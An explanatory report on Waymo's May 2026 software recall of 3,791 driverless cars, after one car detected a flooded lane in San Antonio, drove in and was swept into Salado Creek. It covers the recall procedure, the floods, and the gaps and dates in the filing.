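# Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded higher-speed roads

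## Driverless taxis and how a US safety recall works

In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published the driverless-taxi company Waymo's recall of the driving system in 3,791 cars. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road, slow down, and still drive into it. On 20 April, the day one of its empty cars entered floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, Waymo tightened the limits on its fleet's driving, but it had no permanent fix ready when it filed the recall.

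Waymo owns all of the cars and could change their operating limits itself, so no car went to a workshop and no owner received a letter. A basic understanding of how such a car drives and what American law requires of its manufacturer helps explain why this still counts as a recall.

### How a robotaxi drives

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, makes the ADS and buys the cars from ordinary manufacturers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the company's own account of its safety process, lists the sensors Waymo adds: lidar, radar, cameras, inertial units and audio units. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance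 and shape of whatever they hit. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Cameras supply colour, so the car can read a traffic light. The inertial units track the car's motion, and the microphones in the audio units pick up sirens.

The car also carries a detailed map of the streets it serves, including their lanes, kerbs, signals and speed limits. It compares its sensor readings with the map to locate itself far more precisely than satellite positioning alone would allow. Waymo can also mark a stretch of road on the map as off limits, so that its cars plan their routes around it. The company made map changes of this kind as part of its response to the flood.

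Perception software turns the raw signals into things with a type, a place and a speed, such as a parked van, a cyclist or a sheet of standing water. Prediction software then estimates what the moving ones will do over the next few seconds. In December 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported Waymo's disclosure that it uses both fast- and slow-thinking AI to anticipate other road users. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and the car steers, brakes or accelerates to follow them. The cycle repeats many times a second. Detecting something and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, so a car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly.

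In an unexpected situation, the ADS can call on remote Waymo staff, who confirm what the car is detecting, add context, and sometimes direct it to pull over. They cannot steer it. Webb and colleagues add that the ADS does not need this help for anything safety-critical or time-critical. That limits what remote staff can do about deep water on a fast road. At 40 mph, the speed limit where the San Antonio car entered the water, a car covers about 18 metres every second, so the ADS has to make the decision to brake.

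### Scope of operation

No automated driving system (ADS) on the road today can drive everywhere. Each has a scope of operation, which is the set of roads, weather and times its company has approved it to drive in. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Waymo widens the scope in steps. In a new place, its staff first drive the cars themselves, then let the ADS drive with a trained operator on board, and later remove the operator.

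Geography is the easiest of these limits to enforce, since the ADS will not accept a pick-up point, destination or route outside its territory. Weather is harder because it can change during a trip. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that a car may get caught in conditions beyond its design, and say it should detect them and bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop. Flooding complicates this because the rain may be within the approved limits even when the road has become impassable.

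A company can also limit where and when its cars operate without changing the code that drives them. For example, it can exclude certain roads or suspend driving on them when heavy rain is likely. Waymo's interim remedy, the temporary measure that lowers the risk until a permanent fix exists, was a limit of this kind.

The flood recall covers Waymo's 5th and 6th generation systems, which are packages of sensors, computers and software. The 5th generation is installed on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. The 6th entered service on the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a January filing with California's public utilities regulator, cites the state's approval of the Ojai and a larger operating territory. Jaguars probably accounted for most of the 3,791 systems in the flood recall, since a recall that Waymo filed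 in June 2026 lists 3,871 systems of the 5th generation alone.

### What counts as a safety defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines a defect loosely, as any defect in the performance, construction, components or materials of a vehicle or its equipment. NHTSA (2016) explained how it and the courts interpret that definition in a guidance bulletin on automated technology. The bulletin has no legal force of its own, but it is the clearest statement of the agency's thinking on self-driving cars.

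Software and its later updates count as motor vehicle equipment. A product is defective if it fails a "significant number" of times in normal operation, meaning any number that is more than trivial, even if the engineering cause is unknown. If the cause is known, as it may be with software, the agency considers the product defective even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

For a recall, the defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which depends on the harm it could cause in future. In a 1977 case over General Motors carburettors that could start engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonably large. Some hazards, including loss of vehicle control, can qualify however few injuries are expected. Waymo named loss of control in its flood filing, so it made little legal difference that the San Antonio car was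 empty and no one was injured.

### The procedure

A manufacturer has five working days to file a recall report with NHTSA after it determines that a safety defect exists. This deadline comes from Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety rules, which NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) sets out in full. In the report, the manufacturer must identify the affected products, explain how they differ from similar products outside the recall, and estimate what share of the recalled products have the defect. It must also describe the defect and the risk, give a dated chronology of the events that led to its decision, and explain how it will remedy the problem. If some details are not available by the deadline, the manufacturer can submit them later.

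Waymo took all five working days allowed to report the flood recall. It made its decision on Friday 24 April, and NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the report to Friday 1 May. Waymo did not yet have a final remedy, the permanent correction that completes a recall, so NHTSA told it in the same letter to file an amended report.

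NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) explains that, under Part 577, a vehicle's manufacturer must write to every registered owner by first-class mail within 60 days of filing its report, in an envelope marked as a safety recall notice. If the remedy is not ready by then, the manufacturer must write again when it is. The letters are meant to persuade owners to bring their cars in.

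The repair is free to the owner. The U.S. Code lets the manufacturer choose between repairing the vehicle, replacing it with an equivalent one, and refunding the price less depreciation. If a repair is inadequate, the manufacturer must choose one of the other two options. The manufacturer then has to report its progress to NHTSA every quarter for eight consecutive quarters and once a year for the next three years. Congress added this schedule to the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* in 2021. The quarterly reports include the number of vehicles repaired and the number that the manufacturer cannot reach because they have been exported, stolen or scrapped.

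### What "voluntary" means

The Next Web (2026), like much of the press, described the flood recall as voluntary, which is accurate in a narrow sense. Under the statute, a recall can begin in two ways. NHTSA can decide that a defect exists and order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy, but it must first let the company argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. The manufacturer can also decide on its own that a defect exists, as Waymo did.

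A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners or risk civil penalties. The only exception is if the manufacturer applies for an exemption on the ground that the defect is inconsequential for safety and NHTSA grants it, which NHTSA can do only after inviting public comment.

A company could therefore delay its duty by delaying its decision. To prevent this, NHTSA (2021) told the carmaker Tesla in a letter that the five-day limit runs from the earlier date when a manufacturer should have known of the defect, whatever date the company gives for its decision. That date is harder to prove, and outsiders can seldom judge it without the company's internal records.

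### Recalling software

The letter to Tesla also established the agency's position on fixes delivered over the internet. Tesla had updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to better recognise parked emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices for its Autopilot system* (2021) reported NHTSA's response that an update which mitigates an unreasonable safety risk needs a recall notice like any other repair. In this sense, a recall is a legal status that brings a public report, a remedy and a period of supervision, and the car may not have to be moved for the repair.

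A recalled car does not have to leave the road either. The statute's section on remedies contains no general ban on driving one. It does bar dealers from selling or leasing new cars under recall before they are repaired, and it puts similar limits on rental companies. If a car has no permanent remedy yet, a rental company may still rent it out, provided the recall notice specifies a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk and the company has made it. A manufacturer or NHTSA may advise owners to park a recalled car, but for a software fault that appears only in certain conditions, keeping the car out of those conditions may be enough. How well that works depends on how reliably the company can tell where the conditions are.

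Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can skip most of the remaining steps in a recall. In its flood filing, Waymo states that it applied the interim remedy to every affected car on 20 April and therefore has no owners, dealers or distributors to notify under Part 577. In an earlier recall over school buses, all the affected cars already had the corrected software by the time Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An ordinary carmaker can spend years trying to get the last vehicles repaired. Waymo has little trouble getting a fix onto every car, so the main question is whether the fix works.

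The recall rules fit a company-owned taxi fleet a little awkwardly. Part 573 refers to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", but Waymo files under it even though it owns and runs its cars. NHTSA's letter on the flood recall includes the usual reminder to submit drafts of the letters to owners. The notification rules cover owners, lessees and the trade, but not passengers, who are the people most exposed to the defect. Riders learn of a Waymo recall from NHTSA's website, from the news, or from Waymo if it chooses to tell them.

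### Waymo's two safety bodies

Since the law leaves the first decision to the manufacturer, it matters who inside Waymo makes it. Two bodies share the work.

The Field Safety Committee deals with events on the road. Webb and colleagues write that its members come from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams. The committee reviews reports from employees, riders, suppliers or the public, sends them to the right staff for analysis and decides whether Waymo must act. In urgent cases, engineers on call around the clock can stop all or part of the fleet. The committee can order quick restrictions or fixes, and it also considers what to do when the maker of the underlying car announces its own recall.

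The Safety Board sits above it and is made up of executives from safety, engineering and product. The Board decides whether to conduct a recall. It also has final approval over each new software release, after a cross-functional group checks the release against targets set in advance and makes a recommendation, according to slides by Waymo's Victor (2021). In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), Waymo also gives the Board a role in judging readiness for new cities. The executives who approve a release therefore later decide whether it contains a safety defect. They know the system well, but they are being asked to find fault with something they approved.

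A recall over freeway construction zones shows how the two bodies divide the work. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026, a day after seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates the report to 12 June. That was within five working days of the Board's decision, but more than three weeks after the committee restricted freeway driving.

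## The San Antonio floods of April 2026

San Antonio was one of Waymo's newest cities when floodwater carried away one of its cars. Waymo had started service there in February 2026 with dozens of Jaguar I-Paces, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a reprint of a San Antonio Express-News report. The cars served about 60 square miles, bounded by Interstate 10 to the south and west and Loop 410, a ring road, to the north and east. Airport rides began on 31 March. Over the next three weeks, two of the cars drove into floodwater.

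### A city prone to flash floods

San Antonio lies in a part of Texas that locals call Flash Flood Alley. San Antonio Report's *San Antonio flooding leaves 1 dead after storms bring inches of rain* explains that the shallow soil and limestone bedrock absorb little water, so creeks can rise quickly in a heavy storm. Some roads cross these creeks at low-water crossings, where the pavement dips close to the creek bed. These crossings may be dry for most of the year but can become dangerous within minutes of a downpour.

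Flooding killed 13 people in San Antonio on 12 June 2025. The airport recorded 3.98 inches (101 mm) of rain between 2:51 and 3:51 that morning, the highest hourly rate since 1934, according to KSAT's *Timeline the devastating San Antonio floods that killed 13 people* (2026). NPR (2025) reported 6.11 inches of rain for the day and more than 70 water rescues. FOX Weather's *Nearly a dozen killed after flash flooding swamps San Antonio area* reported that the flood closed 40 low-water crossings in Bexar County, which contains San Antonio, and that Leon Creek rose 13 feet in two hours at Loop 410.

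Motorists were among the dead. San Antonio Report describes water sweeping vehicles off an access road beside the Loop 410 freeway at Perrin Beitel Road, and attributes all 13 deaths to that spot. That is probably too many, since The Watchers' *Historic flash floods in San Antonio leave 11 dead* (2025) relayed a local television station's report of deaths on both the West Side and the Northeast Side. More flooding later that summer brought the year's toll to at least 15, the city's highest in decades.

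*San Antonio's 10 most dangerous flood-prone areas, according to SAFD* (Santos, Heath and colleagues, 2026) contains the fire department's ranking of sites by high-water rescues from 2015 through 2025. Seguin Road at Salado Creek came first, followed by Old O'Connor Road and Hollyhock Road. Some of the danger is predictable, because the same few areas accounted for dozens of calls. The list covers more than low-water crossings. The area around Seguin Road, for example, includes the access roads of Interstate 35. Joe Arrington, the department's spokesman, warned that even an inch of water could stall a car and leave its driver stuck when a surge arrives from upstream.

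### The first car

About two weeks before 20 April, a Waymo got stuck in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) reported that the car was empty and no one was hurt. Futurism's *Call of the Puddle* described the place as a mildly flooded crossing. The car needed a tow but did not appear to be at risk of floating away.

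"About two weeks" suggests a date around 6 April, which is hard to match to a storm. The National Weather Service's *April 2026 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2026) describes only one earlier storm that month, on 11 and 12 April, and its heaviest rain fell over the southern Edwards Plateau and the Coastal Plains. But about 3 of the 7.46 inches of rain that San Antonio received in April fell on days other than the 20th.

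Either the two-week estimate is off by several days, or the car got stuck after rain too ordinary to be mentioned in the monthly review. The second possibility would be more worrying for a taxi company, because suspending service during exceptional storms would not have kept the car out of the water.

### The storm of 20 April

On Monday 20 April, thunderstorms stalled for hours along Interstate 35, which runs through San Antonio. Morris reports a narrow band of 5 to 6 inches of rain from the city's northeast to the town of McQueeney. The airport received 4.42 inches (112 mm), nearly twice its average for the whole of April. It was the airport's third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

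The public had hours of warning. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026), issued at 2:48 p.m., kept an existing flash flood warning in force until 5 p.m. for an area that included northeastern Bexar County. By then 2 to 3 inches of rain had fallen, and forecasters thought another 1 to 2 inches were possible. The statement warned of life-threatening flooding on highways, streets and underpasses, and mentioned a swift-water rescue in the northeastern part of the county at 2:10 p.m. It rated the damage threat "considerable", the middle of three levels. FOX Weather counted two warnings with that rating in the San Antonio area that day.

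Koithan reported in the San Antonio Current that drivers also received phone alerts advising people to avoid travel if possible and to turn around at flooded roads. The city was in the middle of Fiesta, its annual festival, and organisers cancelled that night's river parade.

### Into Salado Creek

Waymo still had at least one empty car on the road. According to Waymo's recall report, the car detected the flood on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into the water. The current then carried it into Salado Creek.

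The exact place and time of the car's loss are uncertain. Waymo did not give the location, as WMMO (2026) noted at the time, and the recall report does not include the city or the road. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, places the road near Salado Creek, but the creek runs the length of the city's eastern side. Government Technology puts the loss on the night of 20 April, which would mean the car was driving several hours after the afternoon warning. San Antonio Report says forecasters extended the warning several times, but it is unclear whether it still covered the car's location when the car reached the water.

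Accounts also differ on the day. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026) dates the loss to Tuesday 21 April. The recall report gives 20 April, as do most local accounts. The recall report is more reliable, since Waymo had the car's records and a legal duty to give the regulator an accurate chronology.

The car was probably a Jaguar I-Pace. The recall report does not specify the model, but Government Technology describes the local fleet as I-Paces. An unrelated San Antonio crash that month, which Waymo reported to NHTSA, also involved an I-Pace.

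Waymo was still trying to recover the car on Tuesday evening and succeeded on Friday 24 April, the day its Safety Board decided on the recall. A city spokesman told the Express-News that park police had let the company onto the Greenway Trail, a path along Salado Creek, to reach the car near Pletz Park. The recovery took most of the day. Waymo said it had worked with local emergency teams and thanked the city's first responders, but the fire department said it had taken no part in the recovery.

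A man died in the same creek that night. Police went to J Street Park at about 6:44 on Tuesday morning after reports of someone calling for help from the trees. They found him clinging to a limb in the water and asked for a rescue team, but he fell silent before it arrived, and firefighters later recovered his body. The water had peaked at 6:15 a.m. at the Loop 13 gauge, farther down the creek, where Morris classes the flooding as minor, the lowest category.

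Human drivers, like the Waymo, drove into floodwater. San Antonio Report counts 24 high-water calls to the fire department between Monday morning and Tuesday morning, while FOX 26 Houston's *1 dead as San Antonio flooding prompts dozens of high water calls* (2026) counts 26. Most calls involved cars that had stalled in the water. Only one required a full rescue, in which firefighters used a ladder truck to take two people from a vehicle near Pinn Road.

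These numbers are not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars handled floods better or worse than people did, because many drivers who get stuck never call the fire department and many others stay home in a storm. Still, two cars out of a few dozen is a poor record for one month.

### The suspension

Waymo stopped its San Antonio service on the Monday of the storm. *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (KSAT, 2026) reports the company's account that an unoccupied car had entered a flooded road "during a period of intense rain" and that a flow of water had pulled it in. Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli said service would return "when it's safe to do so". A later statement described the car as "caught in the rising waters", which makes the loss sound like bad luck. None of these statements mentioned that the car had detected the water before driving in,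 a fact the recall report later disclosed.

Waymo had previously stopped service for up to a few days at a time, during floods in Phoenix, protests in Los Angeles and a power cut in San Francisco. More than a week after the San Antonio flood, Government Technology called the stoppage there the company's longest known. By then, Waymo was testing its cars on local roads with trained specialists on board, and said it was reviewing its operations to "refine our flood monitoring mitigations".

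San Antonio flooded again on the morning of Friday 1 May, while the service was down. Storms closed around 30 roads in and around the city, according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio flooding appears to have turned deadly, rain clears* (2026). Police recovered a man's body from San Pedro Creek, near downtown.

Clayton reported on 10 May that Waymo expected to reopen that week. Three days later, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026) reported that the cars were driving themselves again but would carry no passengers until further notice. *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reported that passenger service resumed in September.

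Local authorities had only a small direct role. The park police gave Waymo access to the creek, and the Express-News asked the city police for their records of the incident. Clayton noted broader questions about how driverless cars interact with emergency crews in severe weather. Rescuers who find a robotaxi in a flood need to know quickly whether anyone is inside, which can be difficult.

The area's larger response to flooding predates the Waymo incidents. After the 2025 deaths, Bexar County approved a state-funded programme to install warning sirens in high-risk areas. The county is also working with the San Antonio River Authority on a new system for monitoring local waterways. Better water-level data could help a robotaxi company decide which roads to avoid, if the company receives it in time.

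### What the first incident could have taught

By early April, Waymo knew that its cars could drive into standing water. In Phoenix, cars with passengers had become stuck in floodwater, including during a September 2025 storm that led to a three-day pause. In October 2025, a Jaguar was damaged when it drove through standing water in Austin at 20 mph shortly after 12:30 a.m., according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA. The incident at McCullough Avenue was another warning, this time in San Antonio.

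How much Waymo could have learned from the earlier incident depends on what the car detected. If the car recognised the flooded lane and drove in anyway, it showed a milder version of the behaviour that Waymo later reported as a defect. If it missed the water or mistook it for a shallow puddle, the problem lay in perception and called for a different fix. The recall report does not show which happened, because its chronology starts on 20 April and leaves out that incident. The omission may be innocent, since the recall covers only higher-speed roads and Waymo may not have counted the first road as one.

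Whether both San Antonio cars had the same fault could also matter legally, because of the five-day reporting deadline. If they did, the regulator could argue that Waymo should have known about it before its Safety Board met on 24 April. One car stuck in shallow water would be weak evidence for that on its own, though the Phoenix and Austin incidents would strengthen the case.

Waymo could take precautions without a full diagnosis. It restricted its fleet on 20 April, the same day it lost the second car, so it presumably could have done so two weeks earlier. It may already have had some limits in place, since the recall report calls the 20 April restrictions "additional", but any such limits did not keep the second car out of the flood.

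The fire department had a decade of rescue records, so blocking the worst sites on the map would have been a sensible start, but not enough, because the calls on 20 and 21 April came from all over the city. A rule that took empty cars off the road during a serious flash flood warning would have covered more locations, though Waymo would have lost some rides on a few days a year. The rule would probably have saved the second car if the warning was still in force that night. The first car may have reached floodwater on a day with no warning, in which case it would have had to detect the danger and stop.

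## What Waymo told the regulator: recall report 26E026

Waymo's recall report is four pages long, and much of it is blank. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Address for submitting required reports and other information* requires manufacturers to use NHTSA's templates, which include separate forms for vehicles and equipment. Waymo used the equipment form because it makes the driving system but buys the cars. The "E" in the recall number, 26E026, stands for equipment.

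Some of the fields Waymo left blank are unimportant because they did not apply. Waymo listed no outside supplier because it makes the system itself, and no other manufacturers that bought the part because it keeps the cars it equips. It listed no violated federal safety standard because it was reporting a defect, which can exist without a violation. It also left out a plan to reimburse owners for earlier repairs, since it is the only owner. The blanks for the cause of the defect and the type of remedy matter more.

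The words "Do Not Drive Park Outside" appear next to "Consumer Advisories". They are probably the labels of two tick boxes rather than warnings about this recall. The same words appear in the report on freeway construction zones that Waymo filed in June 2026, and in the 2 July version of that report, in which Waymo states that its cars had begun to return to freeways.

### Which systems the recall covers

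Waymo counted 3,791 units, each the ADS in one car. They are 5th and 6th generation systems, as they stood before the operational changes of 20 April 2026, in cars capable of driverless operation. Waymo used its records of each car's capabilities and software to exclude systems in cars that need a human driver. The total is therefore a good guide to the size of the driverless fleet, though some of those cars may have been in repair or testing.

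The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) described the 3,791 figure as Waymo's first effective disclosure of its US fleet size. But the article also mentions the December 2025 recall over school buses, which had already given a rough idea of it by covering more than 3,000 cars. Waymo's June report covers 3,871 fifth-generation systems alone, with production dates up to 19 May. That is 80 more than the total for both generations on 20 April, so Waymo seems to have added at least 80 driverless cars in a month.

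The production dates in the flood report run from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. The last date is the day Waymo changed its operating limits, whereas in an ordinary recall it is often the day a factory stopped making the faulty part. An identical system that entered service the next day would fall outside the recall because it would have started under the new limits. Waymo does not explain the first date, which is the same in the June report. It may be when the first 5th generation system became capable of driverless operation.

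The Washington Times (2026) took these to be the dates when the cars were made. That is probably wrong, since the dates apply to the driving system and some of the cars are older. One Jaguar operating in Phoenix in September 2025 was a 2021 model, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA.

Waymo estimated that 100% of the units had the defect. NHTSA requires manufacturers to estimate what percentage of the recalled items "actually contain" it. If a carmaker recalls 10,000 cars because a few bolts in a batch were weak, the estimate might be 2%, and a mechanic would have to inspect each car to find the weak bolts. All 3,791 of Waymo's cars ran the affected system, so none had to be inspected to determine whether it had the defect.

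Despite the 100% figure, the defect matters only when a car comes across a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and even then Waymo says only that the car "may" fail to stop. Most of the cars had probably never been in that situation. Waymo gives no estimate of how often a car would fail to stop, and the regulator does not ask for one on the form.

### The defect in one sentence

In its one-sentence description of the defect, Waymo writes that on "higher speed roadways" its car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

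Waymo does not put a number on "higher speed" in the report. The only speed given is the 40 mph limit on the road where the San Antonio car entered the water, so roads with that limit evidently count, but it is unclear whether a 35 mph street would. Waymo does not give the car's own speed, saying only that it continued "at reduced speed".

Without a threshold, it is hard to tell which of Waymo's earlier floodwater incidents involved the same defect. In August 2025, a car drove into standing water in Phoenix at 9 mph, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA. In September, the 2021 Jaguar entered water across a Phoenix road at 13 mph. The car damaged in Austin that October was travelling at 20 mph. All three needed a tow.

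A car that had slowed down on a 40 mph road could also have reached the water at these low speeds. The published crash reports omit the street names, so outsiders cannot look up the speed limits. The accounts also leave out whether the cars had recognised the water as a hazard. In the Austin report, Waymo told NHTSA that the car was within its approved scope of operation.

"May slow but not stop" means the car could respond to the water by slowing down but still keep driving. Waymo does not disclose how far away the car was when it detected the flood, how much it slowed, or whether it requested help from remote staff. The distance matters most because it would show whether the car detected the water too late to stop or had plenty of room and kept going.

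"Potentially untraversable" refers to what the car could detect before it entered the water. Elsewhere in the report, Waymo calls the flooded section of road "untraversable", which it knew by then because it had lost a car there. The defect therefore concerns what the car does when it cannot determine whether a lane is passable. Under a literal reading, a car shows the defect whenever it detects a potentially untraversable lane and does not stop, even if the water is shallow enough to drive through. Waymo does not give a depth, a speed of current or a probability at which water becomes potentially untraversable.

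Part 573 calls for "both a brief summary and a detailed description" of a defect. Waymo's sentence is adequate as a summary but thin as a detailed description. Waymo gave more detail in its December 2025 school-bus report, explaining that cars that had stopped for a school bus would start moving again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. It also described the relevant design of the system, including features meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles.

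### No cause and a single event

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. This probably did not break any rule, because Part 573 does not list the cause as a separate requirement. Waymo also left the field blank in its June report, but there it explained in the description of the defect that the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The flood report contains no such explanation.

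Waymo may not have known the cause yet. Its Safety Board met four days after the flood, and a company can conclude that a safety defect exists before its engineers know the cause.

Some news reports seemed to give a cause anyway. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that "a software defect caused some vehicles to drive into flooded roadways". The fault may well lie in the software, but that does not explain why the car kept going. It could have misjudged the depth, given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, or followed a rule that wasn't designed for floods. The article also refers to "some vehicles", but Waymo's chronology includes only one.

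That chronology has three entries: the flood on 20 April, the new restrictions later that day, and the Board's decision on 24 April. Part 573 requires the manufacturer to list all the principal events behind the decision, summarize field reports, and give the dates it received them.

KSL's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis over risk of entering flooded roads*, a Reuters story, reported that the San Antonio incident prompted Waymo to review similar scenarios. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* also mentioned the review. The review presumably explains why Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet after losing one car, but in the report Waymo writes only that the Board "reviewed information about this issue".

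It is unclear whether those scenarios came from real roads or from simulation, and how often the system got them wrong. If Waymo reviewed the strandings in Phoenix and Austin, or the one in San Antonio earlier in April, and found the same behaviour, it should arguably have listed them. If it relied on simulations, it may have had no other field reports to summarise.

The June chronology is much more detailed than the flood report. Waymo lists 13 events across three dates, gives their general locations and describes the meetings of its Field Safety Committee. The flood report mentions neither the committee nor San Antonio. The connection to San Antonio comes from Waymo's public statements and local reporting, although the Washington Times, relying on the San Antonio Express-News, said the flood report named the city.

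### Why the dates differ

News reports disagree about when Waymo filed the recall because the paperwork contains several dates and Waymo supplied another.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 April | The car enters the water and Waymo restricts its fleet |
| Friday 24 April | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| Thursday 30 April | Waymo files the recall, by its own account |
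| Friday 1 May | Waymo files the recall, according to NHTSA's letter |
| Wednesday 6 May | Submission date on the published version of the report |
| Monday 11 May | NHTSA sends its letter of acknowledgement |
| Tuesday 12 May | NHTSA announces the recall to the public |

ABC7 News attributed the 30 April filing date to Waymo, and both The Next Web and the Miami Herald used it. NHTSA recorded 1 May. The dates may differ because Waymo filed late on Thursday evening in California, when it was already Friday in Washington. Either date met the five-day deadline, which fell on 1 May.

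The 6 May date is more misleading because a first filing that day would have been three working days late. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributed a 6 May report to NHTSA, but Waymo wrote it.

Waymo had almost certainly filed a version of the report before the 6 May form. The submission date on the form changes whenever a manufacturer submits a new version. In the freeway recall, for example, NHTSA dated Waymo's report 12 June, but the form is dated 17 June and a later version is dated 2 July. The 6 May form also includes the recall number, which NHTSA assigns. The public flood report is therefore probably a second version, and it is unclear what Waymo changed, if anything.

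Waymo's report is dated May 1, and NHTSA sent its letter ten days later. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026) gave the letter the report's date, referring to a "May 1 recall letter" from NHTSA.

NHTSA posted its public alert on 12 May (TTNews, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, 2026), 22 days after the flood. Waymo's restrictions were in force throughout that period, but its passengers had no public notice that a car could detect a flooded lane and still drive into it.

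### How NHTSA described the defect

NHTSA's summary of the defect, which several news reports quoted, said that on faster roads a car might "slow and then drive into standing water". This is clearer than Waymo's "slow but not stop" because it includes where the car ends up, but it omits that the car had detected the water. Someone who read only the summary could assume that the car had slowed down for the rain and then hit water it hadn't detected, which would be a different fault.

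NHTSA's subject line, which refers to a flooded roadway, is closer to what happened than "standing water" is. "Standing water" could mean an ordinary puddle, but Waymo limited the defect to water that might be impassable, and a current swept away the San Antonio car.

Waymo and NHTSA also described the risk differently. Waymo wrote that entering an untraversable flooded road "can result in loss of vehicle control". It did not mention crashes, fire, death or injury, all of which are listed in the form's prompt. NHTSA added the words "increasing the risk of a crash or injury".

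Waymo had just reported a safety defect to the government, but it used milder language in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that it had found "an area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes specific to higher-speed roadways", according to the Miami Herald. The statement called the recall voluntary and did not describe what the car had done.

NHTSA wrote the summary but did not discover the problem. KSL's Reuters story credits Waymo with identifying the risk, which fits the chronology, although The Next Web reported that Waymo was recalling the cars "after federal regulators identified a software flaw". In its letter, NHTSA acknowledges Waymo's report and asks the company to check the agency's summary against its own records. The letter contains no findings from an investigation. TTNews noted that NHTSA had two investigations of Waymo open at the time, one concerning a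 robotaxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and the other concerning school buses. These may have added to the confusion.

### The missing remedy

Waymo kept its cars on the road during the recall. In the recall report, it states that they "operate using the latest scope of operation", meaning under tighter limits. Two days after NHTSA announced the recall, the Miami Herald quoted the company as providing more than half a million trips a week. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported in September that Waymo had pulled all 3,791 of its cars after another one was stranded in Atlanta in May, but that number comes from the flood recall, which Waymo had decided on almost a month before the Atlanta storm.

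NHTSA called those limits an "interim update", which the Miami Herald reported as an interim software update. Waymo described them more narrowly, saying it had changed the maps and added weather-related controls to make its cars less likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Nothing in the report suggests that Waymo had changed what a car would do if it encountered one anyway.

This makes Waymo's definition of the recalled product a little odd. The recall covers the ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", as if the changed system were a different product. But a car under the new limits could presumably still slow down and drive into a flood that the restrictions didn't cover. Waymo acknowledged this by stating that it was still developing the final remedy.

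NHTSA's letter noted the gap under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report ("AMENDED 573 REQUIRED"). The rules allow a manufacturer to describe the remedy after its first report, within five working days of confirming the details, so the letter was not a finding that Waymo had broken them.

The freeway recall gives an idea of what NHTSA was asking for. In the 2 July version of that recall's report, Waymo said it began updating the software on 16 June and finished updating all its driverless cars by 29 June. It said the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo supplied all this within three weeks of first reporting the defect.

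Part 573 sets a deadline for reporting a remedy once the manufacturer has the details, but not for developing one, so Waymo had no deadline to develop a remedy for the flood recall. The schedule for progress reports is also unclear, because the first is due after the quarter in which the manufacturer notifies purchasers, and Waymo had no purchasers to notify.

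## Why a driverless car may slow but not stop at deep water

To handle a flooded lane, a robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) has to detect the water, judge how deep it is and how fast it is flowing, and choose whether to stop, turn round or drive on. According to Waymo, the car in San Antonio detected the water but drove on at reduced speed. The system therefore failed either to judge the water correctly or to choose the right response, unless it detected the water too late to stop.

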